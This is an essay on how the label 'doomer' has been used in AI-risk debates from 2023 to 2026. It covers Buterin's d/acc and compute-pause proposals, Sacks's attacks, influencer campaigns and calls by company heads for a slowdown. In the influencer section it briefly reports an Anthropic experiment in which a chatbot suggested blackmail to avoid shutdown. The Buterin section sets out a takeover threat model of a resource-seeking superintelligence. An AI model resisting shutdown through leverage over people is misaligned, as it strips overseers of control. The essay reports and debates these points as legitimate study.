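Belrose answered at least part of this when a different writer defined optimism as giving good outcomes more weight than they deserve. She objected that she and Pope used the word for a belief that alignment is easy, "along with a couple ethical/political values we espouse". Her definition rules out wishful thinking, but there is no obvious reason why a belief about engineering should come with values. Someone who agreed that AI is easy to control but rejected the politics would have to decide whether they were an Optimist.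 A name that covers both a belief and a set of values is close to becoming the kind of identity that the LessWrong post against "doomer" had warned about.

### Buterin's three roads

Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023) starts from Andreessen's manifesto. The essay is about 10,000 words long, according to Fortune (2023), and opens with three versions of a popular meme of a boy at a fork in the road, with a bright castle one way and a dark, stormy one the other. Buterin explained them in a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation linked to effective altruism.

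In the anti-technology version, the bright castle is behind the boy and the only road ahead leads to the dark one. In the accelerationist version, a bear is chasing him and the only road leads to the bright castle, so he should run. Buterin's own version has both the bear and the fork in the road, so the boy can't stay where he is but has to choose his road carefully.

Buterin meant the bear seriously. He wrote that life expectancy rose so much over the past century that even the two world wars look like dents in the chart, and that delaying technology by ten years would be extremely harmful. But he thought AI belonged in a different category from the printing press or the aeroplane because it is a new type of mind, which may overtake ours much as humans overtook monkeys. He argued that a superintelligent AI with almost any goal would want resources and freedom from interference, and that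 humans live on a planet full of resources and might interfere. Climate change or nuclear war would leave survivors somewhere, he wrote, but an AI that turned against humanity might leave none, even on Mars.

Buterin put the chance of an outcome like extinction at around 10% in 2023. By the time he spoke to Wiblin, he had lowered it to 8% or 9%, mainly because AI had improved less dramatically over the past year than over the year before. Wiblin, whose own figure was similar, called it almost the most inconvenient probability to have, because at one in 10,000 you would speed up and at one in two you would obviously stop, but around 10% it is hard to say what to do. Buterin compared it to Covid, which was deadly enough to frighten people but mild enough for them to argue about.

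Buterin's other great fear was that AI would make tyranny permanent, because it could let a despot watch everyone. OpenAI was serving over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and he worried that a political elite of the same size, or a board of five, could control a country with similar tools, and that robot soldiers would not refuse their orders. These fears made him suspicious of the usual proposal from people worried about extinction, to put the most advanced AI under the control of one international body. He polled people online about whether they would prefer a single group to have a ten-year monopoly on advanced AI or everyone to wait ten years. A majority chose to wait in all nine polls, whether the proposed monopolist was a company, a government or a multinational body, though the polls were small and his followers don't represent the general public.

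He was also unhappy with the opposite plan, in which many competing AIs keep one another in check. Ethereum's developers had tried for years to stop any one program from dominating their network, and it took constant deliberate effort to bring the leading program's share down from over 70% to under 45%. An AI that could improve itself might pull ahead of its rivals too quickly for anyone to make a similar effort.

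The "d" in d/acc stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential, among other things. The idea is to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves without a powerful protector. Buterin's favourite example is Switzerland, whose mountains make it hard to invade and so allow it to leave a lot of power to its cantons. He wanted to build things that give similar protection, such as air filters and quick vaccines against pandemics, more secure computers, and tools like Community Notes, which adds corrections to social media posts when people with opposing politics agree on them. In the long run he hoped people would merge with AI through brain implants so that they would not become its pets.

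Wiblin thought Buterin's essay might be the only thing that both Andreessen and an account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes had ever shared approvingly. Buterin attributed this to having taken each camp's worst fear seriously. Wiblin suspected that many people who seem to be arguing about whether AI will go rogue are really arguing about whether they trust the authorities who would have to prevent it. Buterin also thought that AI safety campaigners told developers to stop and e/acc told them they were already heroes, while d/acc could tell them to keep building but choose more carefully what they built.

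He was also careful with names. He described d/acc to accelerationists as "a subspecies of e/acc", and to effective altruists as a new brand for their old idea of developing protective technologies first. Neither that essay nor his January 2025 follow-up calls anyone a doomer, although the follow-up offers d/acc as an alternative to "domination, deceleration and doom".

Wiblin also offered Buterin a less flattering explanation, that everyone liked the essay because it hadn't picked a side. Buterin answered that policy involves more than choosing whether to go faster or slower. That is true, but somebody still has to make that choice, and the 2023 essay mostly didn't address it.

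### Slowing down the bad

Defence has a more basic difficulty. Buterin's examples of problems that people had solved were smog, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer. People lived with each of these for years before fixing it, and he concluded that one version of a technology often causes a problem that the next version solves. A critic asked what happens if the first version is already enough to kill everyone. Buterin himself had said that AI might leave no survivors, and d/acc is supposed to put defences in place beforehand. Those defences would have to work the first time, against an attacker cleverer than their designers, which is the difficulty Soares had raised about alignment.

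The other problem was a lack of time. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) wrote that the most compelling criticism he had received was that if AI will match humans in three years and become superintelligent in another three, there is no time to build all these good technologies, and somebody also has to "slow down the bad". He conceded that he had not previously proposed a specific way to do that, and he proposed two.

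His first choice was legal liability. If an AI causes serious harm, the victims could sue the person who used it and, since that person may have no money, the companies that built it or offered it as a service. He also suggested making people liable if an AI hacks equipment they own and uses it to do catastrophic harm, which would give many people a reason to improve their security.

If that was not enough, Buterin wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Manufacturers would put a special chip in industrial AI hardware, which would run only if it received three signatures every week, each from a different major international body. The same signatures would work for every machine, so nobody could shut down a rival's computers and quietly keep their own going. This mattered to him because he thought armed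 forces were most likely to cause a disaster, and governments usually exempt them from safety rules. He didn't expect the pause to last long, since whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later, but it would give people time to build the defences.

This is a drastic plan for someone whose last published estimate of doom was below 10%, and many people would call Buterin a doomer because of it. Yet when he debated Guillaume Verdon, the hosts presented it as an argument between two kinds of acceleration. Verdon founded the company Extropic and had promoted e/acc under the name Beff Jezos. The debate first appeared on a podcast from the crypto arm of a16z, Andreessen's investment firm, which posted it again in April 2026 as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* In the chapter list for a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, the segment on whether to slow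 AI down takes up about eight minutes of more than an hour and a half.

By the end of 2026 Buterin's main opponent was Scott Alexander, who shared his worries. Alexander had written against "SURA", short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the view that AI company employees who think they are helping to build something that could end the world should quit and warn governments and the press. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, attacked the post but noted that Alexander still supported a global pause, which he called Plan A. Alexander also wanted to keep Plan C available, in which the more responsible companies race ahead, build the dangerous AI first and use their lead to make it safe.

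Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replied that Plan C was well-intentioned but functionally the same as the openly domineering plans of people who want their own side to win the race, because each relies on the good guys getting there first. He wrote this with some pain, since Alexander had been one of his heroes since he was a teenager, and he claimed only medium confidence in his views. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) lists the safeguards he preferred, including distributed defences and international oversight. Alexander, whose estimate of the risk in 2023 had been about three times Buterin's, was now defending a race, though only as a fallback.

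## Political insult and chosen name: 2025 and 2026

In 2025 "doomer" became a political insult in Washington. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that August that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) explained that Sacks thought the fear of one model dominating the rest now looked far-fetched, because five big American companies were competing to build the best models. OpenAI had just released GPT-5, which many people found disappointing. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the opening of a December 2025 article for MIT Technology Review, quotes another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, calling the notion of imminent AGI "now effectively proven wrong".

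Competition makes it less likely that one company will dominate, but it doesn't reduce the danger Byrnes and Soares had described, that somebody will build an AI nobody can control. It also gives every company a reason to hurry. Thirteen months later, the heads of several leading AI companies were asking for a slowdown.

Critics made three different complaints about the doomers. Sacks and his allies thought doomers were blocking progress. Some critics thought doomers had helped start the race to build AI, and others thought talk of doom was a sales pitch that hid the harm AI was already doing.

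### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks wrote on X that Americans' distrust of AI wasn't organic. He blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a play on President Eisenhower's "military-industrial complex". According to Roytburg's Fortune article *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025), Sacks claimed that a shadow network of effective altruist billionaires had spent $1 billion turning the public against AI.

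Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote the 2023 checklist for spotting doomers and has spent years mapping the groups that want strict regulation of AI or a halt to the most advanced systems. She found hundreds of these groups and traced much of their money to a few donors, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX. Moskovitz's organisation, Open Philanthropy, had given by far the most. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans, and attributed the gap to "propaganda money".

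Open Philanthropy replied that it believed technology had drastically improved human life, and that AI had enormous potential as well as unprecedented risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the groups were "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt claimed. He added that a risk doesn't become less serious just because some rich people believe in it.

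The donors and their money are real. But Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion covers research as well as campaigning, and Open Philanthropy has funded alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, which would be odd if it were trying to turn people against AI. The supposed propaganda also doesn't seem to have made extinction a leading public worry. Adelstein pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who now work on AI safety, found much the same, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The public ranked existential risk last among possible worries about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. If a campaign about extinction had created Americans' distrust of AI, extinction should rank higher.

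Even if Sacks is wrong about the propaganda, he could be right that doomers obstruct progress. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he equated calls for more safety measures with abandoning the race for AI dominance. People who want a halt would agree that they are trying to obstruct something. They think an AI nobody can control would be a disaster for whichever country built it, so they see no benefit in building it first. It is still fair to ask them what people would lose under a halt, as Adam Thierer did in 2023, and Buterin's point about life expectancy suggests they could lose a great deal. The charge poorly describes people who want AI's benefits and support much narrower rules, but Sacks's phrase covers them too.

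### Influencers and a firebomb

Wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. By 2026 some campaigners had decided to address the general public. In April The Philadelphia Inquirer described the last day of an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley for online video creators, including former climate activists and someone who used to post about romance novels. The fellows had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month on more.

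Campaigners wanted the help because other creators could reach far more people. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with another creator got 1.6 million, and an episode of Hank Green's popular science show that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, said he rescued one that had flopped by changing "blackmail" in the title to "murder". The video was about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Spartz based the new title on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

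The people involved defended the work as public education. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, said there was a "massive awareness gap" and that the public gets much of its information from online creators. Green, one of the influencers promoting the doomers' message, was not a doomer himself. He said he wanted his viewers to hear a range of opinions, and that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

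By then super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections, were also using "doomer" for the whole AI safety community. These groups, whose backers included Meta, OpenAI and technology investors close to Trump, accused the community of impeding American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices, denied that safety campaigners were raising the alarm to help AI companies, but he thought many were "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them.

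Nobody seems to have published a count of how often people say "doomer" about AI, or run an experiment on whether hearing the insult changes what listeners think of a person or an argument.

The most serious accusation came after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. Industry insiders, including Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares.

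Liron Shapira, host of the show Doom Debates, then invited on a guest who argued that Yudkowsky's violent language had helped to create the moment. In *Doom Debates!*, Shapira denied that AI doomers were "calling for violence". He gave a longer answer in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, a 2026 interview. He said Yudkowsky's notorious airstrike would come only after elected governments had signed a treaty, somebody had broken it, and the offender had refused to let a peaceful force shut the data centre down. He also said that killing the head of an AI company would not change anyone's policy, and that people who want to bring all of humanity along need democracy.

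Shapira was right about the proposal, which is for governments to enforce a law. But Lehane complained about its effect on an unstable reader, and a writer can have such an effect without intending it. The Substack posts suggest that the alleged attacker knew the book, but they don't show whether he would have been peaceful without it. The same would be true of any warning that many people are about to die, even an accurate one.

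### Who answers to the name

Shapira is the clearest case of someone who has chosen the label. "I myself am a longtime AI doomer," he said in 2025 in Doom Debates' *Liron Debunks The Most Common "AI Won't Kill Us" Arguments*, adding that he had been worried for 18 years, since he began reading Yudkowsky. He seems to use the word simply to describe that worry. He also calls himself "totally a nuclear doomer", because he thinks nuclear war has a 1% chance every year of sending humanity back to the Stone Age.

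His p(doom) is 50% by 2050, where doom means a future that contains less of value than the present. He isn't attached to the exact number and considers any double-digit figure sane. He picked 50% partly to show how far he is from people who say 0.01%, which he finds indefensible. He is a techno-optimist about the period before superintelligence arrives. He has children, saves for retirement, and spends a little more now than he otherwise would. He resembles neither the hooded young man with the cigarette nor the peak-oil doomer with a stock of canned food. When people tell him that a consistent doomer would do something crazy, he says he has trouble thinking what that would be.

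Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has firmly rejected the label. In a July 2025 podcast interview, he said, "I get very angry when people call me a doomer" (Fortune, 2025). He objected to the idea that he simply wanted to slow things down. He said his father's death was behind both his hurry to build AI that helps people and his warnings about its dangers. The host, Alex Kantrowitz, had begun by reminding him of his warning that AI might eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, according to the transcript in The Singju Post (2025).

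In his January 2026 essay on the risks of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei told readers to "avoid doomerism". He meant both the belief that doom is inevitable, which he called false and self-fulfilling, and thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". He thought that some of the least sensible people had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and that they had sounded like preachers or science-fiction writers and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. In his view, this caused a backlash, and by 2026 many politicians were thinking only about AI's opportunities, although the danger was much closer than in 2023.

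Amodei also disagreed with the doomers about AI itself. He attributed to them the argument that an AI trained on many kinds of task learns that power is useful for nearly all of them, and so ends up seeking power in the real world. He thought they had mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof. Anthropic's researchers had found that models pick up a range of humanlike personalities from their training text, rather than single-mindedly pursuing one narrow goal. He still thought such models could be dangerous, since one might conclude that it was in a video game whose object was to defeat everyone else, or develop something like paranoia. He considered misalignment a real risk, but rejected the idea that anyone could show from first principles that it was inevitable or even probable.

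Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that Amodei was "striking down anyone who speaks too plainly" to look like the sensible middle. The complaint has some merit. Amodei uses one name for both fatalism, a belief he argues against, and a quasi-religious manner, which a person can have while being right. This makes it easy to dismiss a blunt forecaster without checking the forecast.

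Most people in the field fall somewhere between Shapira and Amodei. The MIT Technology Review article drew on interviews with 20 people who study or campaign for AI safety. It called them "doomers" throughout, though Obsolete notes that many would rather call themselves AI safety advocates. One of the 20 was Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. He told Fortune (2026) a month later that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because his research pointed to a technical solution to the biggest risks.

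### Helping to start the race

The second complaint came from people who shared some of the doomers' worries. Gary Marcus, who had asked in 2023 whether he was a doomer himself, argued in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that they wanted to slow AI down until people could make it safe, but only sped it up by insisting that AGI was near. He thought they had believed too much of the industry's hype. Such warnings could speed up AI because anyone who hears that an all-powerful machine is a few years away may decide to build it before somebody else does.

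Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the 20 interviewees, said the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought AGI would deserve urgent work even if it were 30 years away. Their replies answer Marcus only in part, because many doomers said AGI was close, and even a correct forecast can start a race.

Anthropic supports the complaint better than any forecast does. Tallinn and Moskovitz, two of the safety movement's most influential donors, invested early in the company, and the movement's grants paid to train people who went to work at AI companies. Kokotajlo's denial was about motives, and Marcus had already granted that the intentions were mostly good.

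A defender can reply that companies would have raced anyway and that the same warnings brought people into alignment research, though it isn't clear how much that research has achieved. Readers of Landau Taylor's critique of the doomers' strategy disagreed about this. One doubted that the past ten years of work amounted to even a tenth of what was needed. A more hopeful reader thought researchers might be on course to solve the problem in a hundred years if technology stood still in the meantime.

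### A hundred million views

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. Within days his post had more than 100 million views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the response with that to Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024, which got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about a million views in two days.

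Coxon had reportedly worked at Anthropic for only six weeks or a few months, but some senior colleagues backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its Alignment Science team, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said the risk was "scary as hell", while Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development.

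Lichtenberg thought the audience had changed more than the argument. Opposition to data centres had become a majority view early in 2026, and by September 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them so quickly was a bad idea. Lichtenberg also suggested an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more believable because they keep hearing it. That can happen with both true and false claims, so 100 million views are weak evidence of whether Coxon was right.

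### Is doom a sales pitch?

Coxon had written, "This is not a marketing stunt," but several critics thought it worked as one. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, published by Fortune in October, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argued that AI companies need investors to believe they are selling the most powerful technology in history. An AI that could end civilisation, Serazio wrote, "can surely handle some work emails". Serazio accepted that the risks might be real and that Coxon might be sincere, but argued that the warnings would still help to sell shares as Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to go public.

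Journalists on the left were angrier. Tenbarge (2026) wrote in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* that "AI doomerism" was a proven way to build hype, and that it terrified ordinary people while AI went on producing pollution, disinformation and fake nude images. Lennard (2026) called talk of extinction "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms" in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. Lennard found the timing suspicious because people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms.

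These critics thought doom talk brought the industry money, whereas Sacks thought it turned customers and voters against AI. The little evidence there is doesn't favour the idea that doom talk is a sales pitch. Lennard acknowledged that AI shares had fallen during the latest round of warnings, and a person who resigns gives up the job that the pitch is supposed to protect. A company may still gain by looking more careful than its rivals. Fortune (2026) called Amodei's January essay as much a "marketing message" as a call to action, and noted that Anthropic's safety work had attracted business customers because it also made the models more reliable.

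The charge of distraction is harder to settle. Bengio, who worked on AI's immediate harms for years and also fears extinction, told Obsolete in an interview that people don't have to choose between the two. Public opinion seems to support him, since alarm about data centres and about extinction rose together in 2026. But legislators don't have time to address all of the public's worries. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for fairness and accountability in AI, told the Inquirer that money pouring into the opposing camps had polarised the field and weakened policy just when civil rights needed more attention.

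### Who wants to slow down?

By July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. In the week after Coxon's thread, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all backed a slowdown. Just over a year earlier, Amodei had been furious with people for calling him a doomer and saying he wanted to slow things down.

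This was less of a reversal than it looks. In his January essay, Amodei had asked only for limited rules while people learned whether the evidence supported stronger ones, but he saw "a decent chance" that much more significant action would eventually be warranted. Still, people who used "doomer" for anyone who wanted to slow AI down would now have to apply the word to the heads of three AI companies.

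The calls didn't win over people who suspected the companies' motives. Lennard pointed out that the people who profit from the AI boom would probably profit from investment in AI safety too. The super PACs had voiced a similar suspicion in the spring, when they said the doomers' rules would favour Anthropic. OpenAI was among those super PACs' backers, and its head had now joined the call for a slowdown.
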